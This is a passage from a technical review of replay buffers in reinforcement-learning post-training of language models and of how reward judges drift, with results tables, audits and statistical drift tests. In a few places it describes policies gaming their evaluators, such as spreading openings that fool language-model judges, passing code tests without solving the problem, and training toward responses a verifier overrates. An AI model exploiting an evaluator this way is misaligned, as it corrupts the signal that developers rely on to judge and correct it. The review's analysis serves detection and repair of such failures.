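The exponential form comes from the effective sample size of n stored rollouts, which is at most n·e^(−KL), where KL is the divergence of π from μ. If the divergence grows equally with every update, this upper bound decays exponentially. But the actual effective sample size can be much lower, and the divergence of a policy that keeps moving in one direction grows faster than linearly at first. The derivation therefore supports lowering the priority of older rollouts but doesn't give a value for τ.

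The experiments used Qwen2.5 models and the algorithm REINFORCE++. After each fresh batch, both replay methods trained on two more batches from a buffer of up to 50,000 rollouts. Their best results were:

| Task | Model size | On-policy | Priorities without decay | FreshPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering with search | 7B | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| AIME mathematics | 7B | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
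| Sokoban puzzles, simple | 0.5B | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| Sokoban puzzles, hard | 0.5B | −0.842 | −0.847 | −0.512 |
| FrozenLake, text | 0.5B | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.305 |
| FrozenLake, images | 3B | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
| Geometry with images | 3B | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

Sokoban scores run from −1 to +3, and the other figures are success rates. Replay did worse than on-policy training on every task without decay and better on every task with it, though two of the gains were under one percentage point. The difference between the replay methods is strong evidence for lowering the priority of older records. The gains over on-policy training are harder to interpret, because FreshPER trained on two extra batches for each fresh one and used different clipping and regularisation settings for the smallest models and for AIME. Replay added little on two easier tasks, one of which the model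 had nearly mastered before training.

The best rate of decay depended on the task. On simple Sokoban, the peak score fell from 2.30 to 1.50 when τ rose from 500 to 1,000, and training failed at 1,500. On text FrozenLake, the best success rate was 0.336 with τ at 1,000, compared with 0.266 at 500 and 0.328 at 1,500.

Another FreshPER test compared runs on text FrozenLake with and without importance weights. With τ at 500, the weights raised the best success rate only from 0.266 to 0.281, but the weighted run was still at 0.281 at step 390, by which point the other runs had declined. These weights correct for how often the buffer selects each rollout, giving frequently selected ones less weight, and not for the difference between π and μ. At full strength they would make the average update the same as under uniform sampling, so the age decay would no longer affect its direction. The test used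 partial weights that increase during training, so the result suggests that softening the priorities helped stability. It doesn't show how well FreshPER would work with an off-policy correction.

### Selecting single rollouts

The ten-step method samples rollouts in proportion to the square root of the absolute value of their advantage. This favours rare outcomes, such as a success on a hard prompt. In the earlier group with seven correct responses and one wrong one, the wrong response has an advantage of −2.65 and each correct one has +0.38, so the method draws the wrong response about 2.6 times as often as any one of the correct ones.

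Averages (%) over five mathematics benchmarks, with standard deviations across runs, were:

| Qwen3 base model | GRPO | Uniform sampling from a mixed pool | Advantage-prioritised replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 11.18 ± 0.19 | 11.30 ± 0.17 | 11.79 ± 0.25 |
| 1.7B | 15.86 ± 0.10 | 15.77 ± 0.41 | 16.46 ± 0.18 |
| 4B | 27.77 ± 0.98 | 26.94 ± 1.70 | 29.43 ± 2.25 |

The gains over GRPO are 0.61, 0.60 and 1.66 points. The largest gain is the least certain because it is smaller than the variation between runs. The uniform baseline mixes fresh and old rollouts in one pool, so the table doesn't separate the benefit of prioritising from the benefit of keeping all the fresh data.

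*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* states that it leaves the remaining off-policy bias uncorrected. Selecting individual rollouts may add to the problem. In a complete group the advantages sum to zero, but in the example the selected ones would average about −0.45, so the update would make the stored responses to that prompt less likely overall. On a hard prompt with one success, the imbalance would go the other way. Keeping groups together avoids this imbalance but means replaying some less informative responses.

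### Separating usefulness from drift

Whether a rollout is too old to replay is separate from whether the model can still learn from it. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (Park and Chang, 2026) measures these two properties separately and replays whole groups of rollouts. A group's headroom is an average over its tokens. A token with probability π contributes 1 − π if its response has a positive advantage, because its probability can still rise by that much, and π if the advantage is negative, because its probability can fall by that much.

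Drift is the average squared log-ratio between π and μ. M2PO uses the same kind of measure to remove tokens, but this trainer uses it to reject whole groups. The trainer goes through the groups in order of stored headroom, recomputes their probabilities under π and accepts those with drift below a limit until it has enough. Park and Chang prove that an accepted group's headroom can't have changed by more than the square root of the drift limit since the group was generated. A limit of 0.01, for example, allows a change of at most 0.1. Recomputing the probabilities requires a pass through the network, but no new text or tool calls.

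Headroom may mainly identify hard prompts. Suppose all responses have the same length and every token has a probability of 0.9. A group with one correct response out of eight then has headroom of 0.80, while a group with seven correct responses has 0.20. In the reported runs, groups with headroom above 0.8 were replayed about twice on average, and groups below 0.8 were replayed less than 0.5 times. Much of the ranking could therefore come from the success rate, which is much simpler to calculate.

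On mathematics, Headroom-Drift averaged 35.3% accuracy, compared with 33.6% for on-policy GRPO with the same number of fresh responses. A simple replay baseline, which reused only the latest groups, has a reported average of 31.2%, but its five benchmark scores average 35.5%. If the individual scores are right, simple replay was as accurate as Headroom-Drift. The search experiments gave similar results, with 35.8% for Headroom-Drift, 35.5% for simple replay and 32.0% for on-policy training. In a later search comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Headroom-Drift led by 39.6% to 37.4%, but each method was run only once.

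Selection helped more clearly when each model had 32 attempts at a problem. On search, the model trained with Headroom-Drift answered 48.8% of questions correctly at least once, compared with 46.2% for simple replay. On mathematics, the listed scores average 55.7% for Headroom-Drift and 45.3% for simple replay. Simple replay may therefore have made the model's answers less varied. On-policy training with 50% more fresh responses scored lower than Headroom-Drift on search, at 32.1%, and took 197 seconds per step instead of 166.

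A group's age was a poor guide to whether it was usable. The drift limit rejected some of the youngest groups, yet 44% of the replayed groups were at least three steps old. The ages ranged from one to seven steps. On the search task, three drift limits, each ten times the previous one, accepted 6%, 40% and 94% of the groups examined. Only the middle limit filtered selectively while keeping training stable. A short trial like this is a practical way to choose the limit for a new task.

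Selection rules can also fail if they set the threshold for success too low. In the geometry experiments, a wrong answer in the right format scored 0.1. The buffer admitted only groups with both successes and failures, and any score above zero initially counted as a success. As the model learned the format, more groups with wrong answers were counted as entirely successful, so fewer and fewer groups entered the buffer. Counting only scores of at least 0.9 as successes distinguishes correct answers from well-formatted wrong ones.

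Another approach, used in *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026), is to select prompts and have π generate new responses to them, which avoids stale responses. This can also reduce the computation spent on prompts whose responses all get the same score, but it still requires generating responses.

### Staying near recent successes

The methods described so far reward a stored success again each time they replay it. *RLEP* does this by adding stored successes to a fresh group. If all eight fresh responses are wrong and the trainer adds two correct ones, the mean score is 0.2, and the advantages are +2 for the stored responses and −0.5 for the fresh ones. The model can then learn from a prompt that would otherwise have given no signal. But rewarding the same successes repeatedly can concentrate the policy on a few ways of solving a problem.

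*DyJR* (2026) instead uses recent successes as a distribution for the policy to stay near. Its penalty is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their average. With u = π/μ for a token in a stored response, the penalty is

$$f(u) = u\log u - (u+1)\log\frac{u+1}{2}$$

The trainer averages this over the stored tokens, multiplies it by 0.05 and adds it to the ordinary GRPO loss. Only the fresh rollouts contribute to the reward part of the update.

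Unlike rewarding a success again, the penalty has no effect when the token's probability hasn't changed, because its gradient, u log(2u/(u+1)) ∇log π, is then zero. If the probability has halved, the penalty pushes it back up with a strength of 0.20. Imitating the response would push it up with a strength of 1 whatever the value of u. The penalty's upward push peaks at about 0.23, when u is near 0.3, and falls to 0.04 when u is 0.01, so it does little to restore an option that has almost disappeared. If the probability has tripled, the penalty pushes it down with a strength of 1.2, so very old successes can hold back useful changes.

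DyJR stores only correct responses, starting with those to prompts that the model solved most often. It aims to preserve several known solutions, so its selection rule is almost the opposite of choosing rare successes. The buffer takes up to 20% of rollouts for the first 20 steps and 5% afterwards, and removes each one after eight steps. Each step combines 4,096 fresh rollouts with 512 stored ones and makes 36 updates.

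On six mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy over three runs was 34.1% with DyJR, compared with 29.8% with GRPO, 31.8% with RLEP and 32.6% with ExGRPO. In a single run with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose less, from 17.3% to 19.5%. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy rose by 3.3 and 5.0 points on two benchmarks for writing database queries.

Much of the gain came from which successes entered the buffer:

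| Responses admitted | Rewarded again, with importance ratios | Used in the DyJR penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Only from prompts with all responses correct | 30.1% | 30.4% |
| Successes from other prompts too | 32.6% | 34.1% |

Changing the objective added 0.3 points with the narrow rule and 1.5 with the broader one. Switching from the narrow rule to the broader one added 2.5 points with the original objective and 3.7 with the new one. Using a fixed reference instead of recent successes reduced the average to 31.7%. All the figures except the 34.1% come from single runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

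DyJR also preserved more of the model's variety than GRPO did. In a test with 16 responses to each of 50 problems, the base model used at least two mathematical approaches on 78% of the problems, compared with 58% after DyJR and 12% after GRPO. A language-model judge grouped the approaches and counted coherent but incorrect ones, so this is evidence of greater variety but not of more correct solutions.

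### How much staleness different studies tolerate

The successful settings range from a few steps to more than a thousand updates:

| Study | Age used | Effect of older data |
|---|---|---|
| Park and Chang | 1–7 steps, depending on drift | not tested by age |
| *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* | up to 10 steps | lower accuracy |
| *DyJR* | up to 8 steps, or 288 updates | lower accuracy, but still above GRPO at 64 steps |
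| *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* | priority usually halves every 347 steps | failure on one task, little harm on another |
| Zheng and colleagues | 256 updates | not included in the comparison |
| Tian and colleagues | up to 1,024 updates | a loss of about two points at 4,096 on one model |

Part of the difference comes from the units. An age of eight steps in DyJR means 288 updates, because each step contains 36. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies delays of up to 512 updates with 64 responses each, or 32,768 responses in total. DyJR generates the same number of responses in eight steps, so its age matches the longest of these delays when measured in responses, though not in updates.

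Updates also differ in how far they move the policy. DyJR used a learning rate of 0.00002, twenty times FreshPER's. In Li and colleagues' runs, the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates predicted the lag. By that measure, DyJR's eight steps are equivalent to 5,760 updates at FreshPER's learning rate. The measure is only a rough guide across different models and tasks, but it shows that DyJR's window doesn't necessarily keep the stored data closer to the current policy than FreshPER's does.

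Results for M2PO and Mu-GRPO, which both trained entirely on stale data, showed that how a method uses old rollouts can matter more than their age. DyJR needs less tolerance for stale data because stored rollouts make up only 11% of its batches and don't contribute to the reward part of the update.

The best age limit also depends on how many useful records are available. When DyJR admitted responses only from prompts it had solved every time, recent successes were scarce, and extending the window from 8 to 32 steps raised accuracy from 30.4% to 31.3%. With the broader rule, the buffer already had enough successes, and the same extension lowered accuracy from 34.1% to 31.7%.

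There is no clear evidence that larger models tolerate less staleness. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, ordinary GRPO lost the most at 4 billion parameters and less at 1.7 billion and 32 billion. FreshPER uses different settings for Sokoban and FrozenLake even though the model is the same size. A limit copied from another study can therefore be far too strict or too loose. Measuring drift on the stored tokens, as Park and Chang do, adapts better to changes in the task and the learning rate.

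## How evaluators drift and what that does to stored scores

The remedies described so far, from importance weights to age limits, do not change stored scores. A score can become unreliable in two ways. In an evaluator version change, the evaluator changes and would now score the same responses differently, so the scores already in the buffer are out of date. In evaluator staleness, the evaluator stays fixed but scores new responses less accurately because the policy now writes different responses. The scores already in the buffer still match what the evaluator would give.

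### Two meanings of judge drift

Researchers use "judge drift" for two different problems. In Li's *Who Drifted*, the judge itself changes, so rescoring fixed items reveals the drift. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a fixed judge that agrees less with human evaluators as the cases it scores change. Its definition also covers a change in the human standard, such as a new company policy on what a chatbot may say. Rescoring Li's fixed items would miss drift in the *PromptOps* sense, because an unchanged judge would score them as it did before.

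The usual fix for a stale judge is to recalibrate it on current outputs, but every recalibration creates a new version of the judge. Kleinkop and colleagues tested recalibration on streams of 500 chatbot turns, which a prompted judge scored from 1 to 5. Their software could rewrite the judge's prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. If it did so every time, a trainer that used all 500 stored scores from a stream would be mixing scores from seven versions of the judge, each covering between 20 and 152 turns.

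To test recovery, the researchers abruptly changed the distribution of human scores after turn 214. Before the change, the rewritten prompts were much more accurate than the original one. Immediately afterwards, this advantage shrank in all twelve configurations, and some runs did worse than the original prompt. In one configuration, the median error on one type of stream was 58% below the original prompt's before the change, 12% above it just after, and 25% below it by the end. All twelve configurations were more accurate than the original prompt by the end, though most by a smaller margin than before the change.

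Recalibration therefore helped, but Kleinkop and colleagues suggest, without claiming proof, that fitting the judge to recent outputs may have made it more vulnerable to the next change. Rewriting the prompt whenever recent errors rose, instead of on a schedule, lowered the same method's average error from 0.53 to 0.47 points. It also required more frequent rewrites, which produced more versions of the prompt. The tests supplied human scores immediately for every turn, which would be impractical in most training runs.

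### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang's comparison of judge upgrades changed only the judge's version. Every judge used the same prompt to assess 348 research proposals, which came from machine-learning conference submissions and had human reviewers' scores. The upgrades were from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 (both 27 billion parameters), Gemma 3 to 4 (27 and 31 billion), and Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 (both 24 billion). Forty-eight proposals served as anchors, of which 12 were sound, 12 had known flaws and 24 were ordinary submissions.

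They describe the score that version v gives to item x as

$$s_v(x) = g_v\big(w_v^{\top}z(x) + b_v\big)$$

Here z(x) lists the judge's assessments of qualities such as soundness and novelty, w_v contains the weight of each quality, b_v is an offset, and g_v converts the total into a score. A new version can differ in three ways:

- A change in b_v moves the origin, making the judge stricter or more lenient towards everything.
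- A change in the relative weights in w_v changes the order, because some items gain more than others.
- A flatter g_v reduces resolution, so that different items get the same score.

The three upgrades gave very different results. Shifts are in standard deviations of the scores, and Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings, from 1 for the same order to 0 for no relation:

| Measure | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
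|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift on the anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Mean shift on other proposals | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter (uncertain) | 0.45 more lenient |
| Separation of sound and flawed anchors, old → new | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| τ between old and new versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| τ between two passes of the same version, old / new | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.34 / 0.76 |
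| Tied pairs | 18% | 26% | 86% |

Qwen mainly became more lenient. The new version scored weak, middling and strong proposals more generously than the old one, by 0.23, 0.37 and 0.41 standard deviations respectively. The two versions also agreed less with each other than either did with itself, so Qwen's ranking of the proposals had changed a little too.

Upgrading Gemma mainly changed how it ranked the proposals. The new version scored the weakest third 0.80 lower than the old version did, the middle third 0.20 higher and the strongest third 0.43 higher. These changes largely cancel in the mean, which makes the upgrade look almost harmless. The new ranking may well be better, since the new version's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges.

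The new version of Mistral distinguished less between proposals than the old one, giving 93% of them the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each score, and when it only had to list defects, it listed more for flawed anchors than for sound ones. The fault was therefore in converting an assessment into a number. Changing the sampling temperature made little difference, but rewording the prompt raised the standard deviation of the anchor scores from 0.31 to 0.53, compared with 0.94 for the old version. On 48 code-review tasks, the most common score made up only 31% of all scores. A test of a new judge therefore has to use the same prompt and type of response as training.

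Mistral's scores clearly show a loss of resolution, but the 59% turnover in its top-ranked proposals, mentioned earlier, is a poor measure of that loss. The corresponding figures for Qwen and Gemma were 37% and 39%. Some of this turnover is sampling noise, since a second pass by the same version also changes the selection. Zhang and Yang put the excess over this noise at 12, 35 and 14 percentage points for Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. Adding the noise back gives totals of about 38%, 52% and 34%, which match the reported turnover only for Qwen. Mistral's top 30% also depends heavily on how the analysis breaks ties, because 86% of its pairs are tied.

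Newer versions of a model may score differently because they know more about the subject. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap between versions by only 0.06 standard deviations, which may be no real change, and irrelevant facts in the same format narrowed it at least as much. The facts covered only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had identified, so better evidence might help more. But a developer can't expect two versions to agree just because they were given the same reference material.

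### Why one conversion curve fails

If a new version changed only the origin, developers could convert old scores without running the new judge on every stored response. Zhang and Yang tested the simplest conversion, a straight line:

$$s_{\text{new}} \approx \gamma\, s_{\text{old}} + \delta$$

The correction was fitted to 24 anchors and had to remove at least two thirds of the mean gap on other proposals. It failed to do so for both Qwen and Gemma. Qwen's gap changed direction and became slightly larger, while Gemma's grew from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations.

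The Gemma failure came partly from the anchors, which the old version had scored only between 6 and 8. The fitted line had a slope of 2.5 and an offset of −11.67, so an old score of 4 would have become −1.67. Fitting the line to a random sample of 80 ordinary proposals helped Qwen, typically removing 81% of the mean gap. For Gemma, it typically removed only 25% and missed the two-thirds requirement in 77% of samples.

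Correcting the mean also left most of the spread in the gap from one proposal to another. Even a line fitted to all of the ordinary proposals reduced this spread by less than 8% for each model. For Qwen, much of the spread may be sampling noise, because two measurements of the proposals' gaps had a correlation of only 0.25. For Gemma the correlation was 0.81, so most of the remaining spread was a real effect of the upgrade.

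A more flexible curve can't solve this problem. Suppose the old judge scored two responses at 0.6, and the new judge scores them at 0.4 and 0.8. Any function of the old score gives both responses the same new score. An increasing curve also preserves every strict ordering in the old scores, so it can't reproduce the new judge's ranking if that judge reverses the order of two responses.

### An audit before changing the judge

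Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 scoring calls on anchors from the judge's own domain. It has three questions, which the developer asks in this order:

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge lost resolution? | more than half of the scores are identical, or the separation of sound and flawed anchors is below 0.30 | do not deploy it |
| Has the order changed? | the two versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself | rescore, or keep the old judge |
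| Has only the origin moved? | more than 10% of items cross the acceptance threshold | calibrate on the anchors |

About 24 anchors were enough for working judges, provided they included both sound and flawed items. The separation test was unreliable for the collapsed Mistral judge, which it flagged in only 51% of resampled anchor sets. Counting identical scores revealed the collapse much more clearly.

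The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing some of the data, then tested them on two new pairs of judges. On the anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and the larger DeepSeek V4 model was 0.42 more lenient than the smaller one. The audit recommended calibration for both pairs. When the GPT judges scored another 220 proposals, the shift was 0.73, so the audit had detected the shift but underestimated its size. The two judges disagreed on whether to accept 33% of these proposals, compared with 12.5% of the anchors. Calibration reduced the disagreement on the 220 proposals to 19%.

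These tests used only the thresholds for resolution and origin. Checking order as well would have changed the recommendation for GPT, because the two versions' rankings of the anchors agreed less with each other (τ = 0.85) than each version's rankings did when it scored them again (0.89 and 0.92). Qwen also fails the order test, although Zhang and Yang treat it as a case for calibration. In all four pairs with repeated measurements, the order changed by more than noise would explain. The ranking of stored training scores determines which responses the update favours, so this is a strong reason to prefer rescoring to a conversion curve if the new judge is sound.

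### How a fixed evaluator becomes stale

A fixed evaluator's error rate depends on the responses it scores. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which language-model judges accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that opened with a promise to solve the problem step by step. Suppose a judge accepts 35% of wrong answers with this opening and 5% of the others. If the opening spreads from 10% to 90% of the policy's wrong answers, the judge's false-positive rate rises from 8% to 32%, even though it would still score each answer as before. Training encourages this spread because each mistaken acceptance rewards the opening.

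*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot evaluation, makes the same argument about accuracy figures. An agreement rate applies only to the kind of rollout it was measured on. One verifier's accuracy differed by eight points between recorded video and model-generated video of the same tasks. The survey also warns that training drives a policy towards the responses a verifier overrates, so good average accuracy before training doesn't guarantee a useful reward later. It found that robotics researchers had not yet measured this effect properly.

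The clearest measurement of staleness comes from image generators, not language models. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) trained Scale-RAE, which can both generate images and judge whether they match their prompts. In one set of runs, a frozen copy of the original weights did the judging. The rank correlation between its scores and those of an external panel of three preference models fell from 0.76 at the start to 0.18 by the end. Performance on GenEval, a benchmark of whether images match their prompts, fell by 7.6 points while the frozen judge's scores rose.

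The frozen judge was still as accurate as before on familiar examples. On 300 fixed pairs of good and bad images, its probability of ranking the good one higher remained 81%. A test set from before training would therefore not have revealed that the judge was failing on current images.

The correlation may have dropped partly because the panel's three models, which were also fixed, became less accurate on the new images. A rank correlation can also fall without any new mistakes when scores bunch together. The GenEval result makes it unlikely that either explains the whole drop. A second generator, Show-o2, also deteriorated when it trained on its own scores, but Chen and Pan did not measure the loss of agreement for that model.

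When the judge shared weights with the generator, updates to the generator also changed the judge. The judge's accuracy on the fixed pairs fell from 81% to 63%, and the GenEval loss grew to 9.4 points. No gradient passed through the score, so training was not directly adjusting the judge to give higher rewards. A language model that scores its own responses with the weights being trained would face the same risk. Every update would create a new evaluator version, so the judge's training step would need to be recorded with each stored score, along with the policy's.

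Chen and Pan also tried updating the frozen judge between five training rounds of 2,000 steps each, using current images that the judge had labelled itself. Each update temporarily raised the judge's agreement with the panel, but the median peak fell from 0.50 after the first update to 0.19 after the fourth. Training on its own labels preserves the judge's existing mistakes, whereas the human scores in the chatbot experiment supplied independent corrections. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole contrast to the labels, and the image result comes from only three training seeds.

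The old responses in a replay buffer may be the ones that the judge scores most accurately, because they resemble those on which developers first checked it. Rescoring them with the same judge would change their scores only by sampling noise. Importance weights can amplify the judge's errors, as they did in the two-response example. In the step-by-step case, reweighting the old wrong answers to match the current policy would raise the weighted false-positive rate from 8% to 32%. The reweighted batch would better represent the policy's responses, but mistaken rewards would make up a larger share of it.

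### What changed scores do to an update

When a single judge scores a whole GRPO group, normalisation removes any constant offset or change of scale in the scores. Cai and colleagues point out that it also removes any correction that only shifts or rescales a reward of 0 or 1.

The offset does not cancel in a group that combines scores from two judges. Suppose four responses are equally good, but an old judge scored two of them at 0.5 and a more lenient one scored the other two at 0.8. The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.15, which gives

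$$\frac{0.5-0.65}{0.15} = -1, \qquad \frac{0.8-0.65}{0.15} = +1$$

The correct advantage is zero for all four. A smaller offset doesn't help in this example. With scores of 0.50 and 0.51, the advantages would still be −1 and +1, apart from the effect of any small constant the trainer adds to the denominator.

Real differences in quality dilute the effect. Suppose each judge scored half the group, the responses in both halves are equally good on average, and the offset is d times the true spread of scores. The average advantages of the two halves are then

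$$\pm\frac{d/2}{\sqrt{1+d^2/4}}$$

An offset of 0.33, the size of Qwen's shift, gives an error of ±0.16. But Zhang and Yang measured that shift relative to the spread across different proposals, and responses to a single prompt are often more alike. If the spread across those responses were a quarter as large, the same offset would give a sizeable error of ±0.55, even though the change looks modest on a chart of average scores.

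When a trainer adds stored responses with their old scores to a group of fresh ones, a change in the evaluator's leniency biases the update in a consistent direction. If the new evaluator is more lenient, the fresh responses look better by comparison, and the update pushes the policy away from the stored ones. A stricter evaluator pulls the policy back towards them. In GRPO, scoring every response in a group with the same evaluator version avoids this problem, even if other groups in the batch use different versions.

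Such shifts affect other training methods more. PPO's critic learns to predict scores, so if the evaluator becomes more lenient by 0.3, every newly scored response at first appears 0.3 better than expected. This error adds noise but averages out over fresh responses. It doesn't average out over stored ones, because the average of ∇ log π over them is no longer zero. Evaluator changes can also matter when developers combine scores. If they add a style score to a correctness score and the new style judge uses twice the range, style counts for twice as much relative to correctness.

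If a new judge would rank the responses in a group differently, the stored scores misdirect the update even when one judge scored the whole group. Suppose the old judge gave four responses scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the new one gives them 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2. The mean and spread are the same, but the first response's advantage falls from +1.34 to −0.45, so training on the stored scores would reinforce a response that the current judge would discourage. How often this happens within a group is unknown, because Zhang and Yang compared different proposals, not alternative answers to one prompt.

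A judge that gives most responses the same score removes most of the training signal and can amplify the rest. If it gives each response that score 93% of the time, independently of the others, 56% of groups of eight have no variation and therefore no effect on the policy. In another 34%, exactly one response gets a different score, and GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 or −2.65, however small the difference. Rescoring a useful buffer with such a judge would replace real distinctions with ties and cause occasional large updates.

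### Filters and priorities based on old scores

Earlier scores also determine which responses are missing from a buffer. Suppose a buffer accepts only responses that score at least 0.6. If the developers adopt a stricter judge, they can rescore the buffer and remove responses that no longer pass. If the new judge is more lenient, some discarded responses would now pass, but the developers can't recover them unless they kept the text. Among the proposals that both GPT judges scored, one third passed the acceptance threshold under one judge but not the other, so switching judges could have changed much of what such a filter accepted.

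Filtering also concentrates the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the policy solves a prompt half the time, 10% of the answers stored as successes are wrong. If it solves the prompt only 10% of the time, half of them are wrong. Stored successes are therefore least reliable on the hardest prompts, where they are most valuable.

An error rate measured before filtering doesn't describe the filtered buffer. Wan and colleagues explain this for conformal prediction, which adds a margin to each score so that the true result falls within that margin at a stated rate. This rate is guaranteed only if later rollouts come from the same population as the calibration data. Selecting rollouts by the verifier's own scores breaks this condition, even if neither the policy nor the verifier has changed.

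Prioritized replay can make a trainer reuse an outdated judgement many times. Suppose two responses are equally good and the same age, but a lenient judge scored one at 0.8 and the judge it replaced scored the other at 0.5. Under FreshPER's sampling formula, the first would enter batches about 33% more often. Sampling by the size of the advantage has a similar weakness. The four equal responses in the mixed group should have had a priority of zero, but their false advantages of −1 and +1 would make the trainer replay them.

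Headroom-Drift Replay is sensitive to the sign of the advantage. A token with a probability of 0.9 has a headroom of 0.1 if its response has a positive advantage and 0.9 if it has a negative one. If a new judge changes a response's advantage from positive to negative, the response could therefore move from near the bottom of the queue to near the top. If the trainer kept the old priority after rescoring, it might rarely draw the response whose update had changed most. These examples follow from the selection formulas, but no one has measured how such changes affect a full training run.

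### Changes to rule-based verifiers

Rule-based verifiers are more stable than language-model judges, but developers still revise them. A new parser may recognise more answer formats, a corrected answer key may reverse a result, or a program that used to pass may fail an added test. Developers have good reason to make such changes during a long project. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis of a mathematics dataset in which more than 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker rejected were correct.

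To describe its mistakes, Cai and colleagues use two rates. The false-positive rate ρ₀ is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and the false-negative rate ρ₁ is the probability that it rejects a correct one. If R* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average observed reward R̃ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R \mid R^*] = (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)R^* + \rho_0$$

If these rates are the same for all responses and add up to less than 1, the mistakes shrink the average policy gradient for fresh responses without changing its direction. With ρ₀ = 0.05 and ρ₁ = 0.35, the average gradient is 60% of its correct size. This holds before GRPO's normalisation and clipping.

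Suppose a better parser reduces ρ₁ to 0.05. Correct answers then get 0.95 on average instead of 0.65, while wrong answers still get 0.05. In a mixed group, a correct stored answer scores 0.30 lower on average than a correct fresh one. Subtracting a constant from all the new scores can't fix this, because only the scores of correct answers have changed. The update would also keep discouraging answer formats that the old parser couldn't read, even after the developers had corrected the fault.

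Rechecking stored answers with the new program usually takes little compute, and some revisions require rechecking only some of the answers. If a revision only makes the parser accept more answers, the old successes remain valid and the developers need to check only the failures. If it only closes a loophole, they need to check only the successes. A buffer that keeps only successes can therefore be updated after a loophole is closed, but not after the parser becomes more lenient, because it no longer contains the failures that the new parser would accept.

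A fixed program's error rates can also change as the policy learns. If the policy learns to write answers in the expected format, false negatives become rarer. If it learns to pass a coding problem's tests without solving the problem, false positives become more common. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real mistakes depend on the response, which the two-rate model ignores. They re-estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. The correction therefore depends partly on that model, so a complete record needs the versions of both the model and the program.

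## Detecting and repairing evaluator drift

Unlike developers who revise their own judge, those who use one through another company's service may not know when its scores change, because the provider can replace the model or edit its instructions without notice. They need a test that detects the change before the buffer fills with scores from two versions. Evaluator staleness needs a different test, because the judge stays the same.

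### Betting on a change in the judge

Li developed the test mentioned earlier to determine whether a product or its judge has changed. The current judge rescores anchors, a fixed set of human-labelled items. The same uncertainty arises in training, where a more lenient judge is especially easy to miss because its higher scores look like progress.

At regular intervals, the judge scores an anchor drawn at random. With y for the judge's score and h for the human one, both between 0 and 1, the test records the gap between them, rescaled to the same range:

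$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}$$

Before monitoring starts, the judge scores every anchor, and the average gap becomes the baseline g₀. A judge that has always scored slightly too high therefore triggers an alarm only if that bias changes.

The test resembles a gambler who bets that the judge has changed. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor by

$$1 + \lambda\,(g_0 - g)$$

where λ is the stake, which may depend only on earlier anchors. This bet pays off if the judge has become stricter, and a second bet with the sign reversed pays off if it has become more lenient. If the judge has not changed, the multiplier averages exactly 1 whatever the stake, so the game is fair. By a result called Ville's inequality, the wealth in a fair game has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100, however long the game lasts. Five scoring criteria and two directions make ten games,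 so an alarm set at 100 has at most a 10% chance of ever going off by mistake.

Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and a stricter judge lowers its scores by 0.15, which lowers g by 0.075. With a stake of 1, each anchor multiplies the wealth by about 1.075, so reaching 100 takes 64 anchors if the scores contain no noise. If the judge lowers its scores by only 0.05, it takes 187 anchors. The real test adjusts its stake to the gaps it has observed, but small changes still need many more anchors than large ones.

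The guarantee assumes that an unchanged judge would reproduce its baseline average. Li treats the baseline as exact because the software keeps the original judge's scores. Zhang and Yang's repeated passes showed that a judge that samples its answers at random gives slightly different scores each time, so a baseline from a single pass is slightly wrong. Over a long run, the test could flag that error as a change in the judge. Averaging several passes reduces the risk.

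### Deciding what changed

A second test of the same kind monitors new outputs for a fall in quality, as measured by the same judge. If the anchor alarm comes first, or follows the quality alarm within a guard window of W items, the verdict is that the judge changed. If the quality alarm comes first and no anchor alarm follows within that window, the verdict is that the product got worse.

Li tried the rule on HelpSteer2, a collection of rated assistant responses, and TL;DR, a collection of rated summaries. Each stream had 1,200 items, with the change at item 300, and each condition had 60 runs. One change replaced the judge Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient on most criteria. The number of anchors and how often the judge scored one largely determined how many runs detected the replacement:

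| Anchors | Frequency | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | every 20th item | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | every 8th item | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | every 5th item | 100% | 83% |

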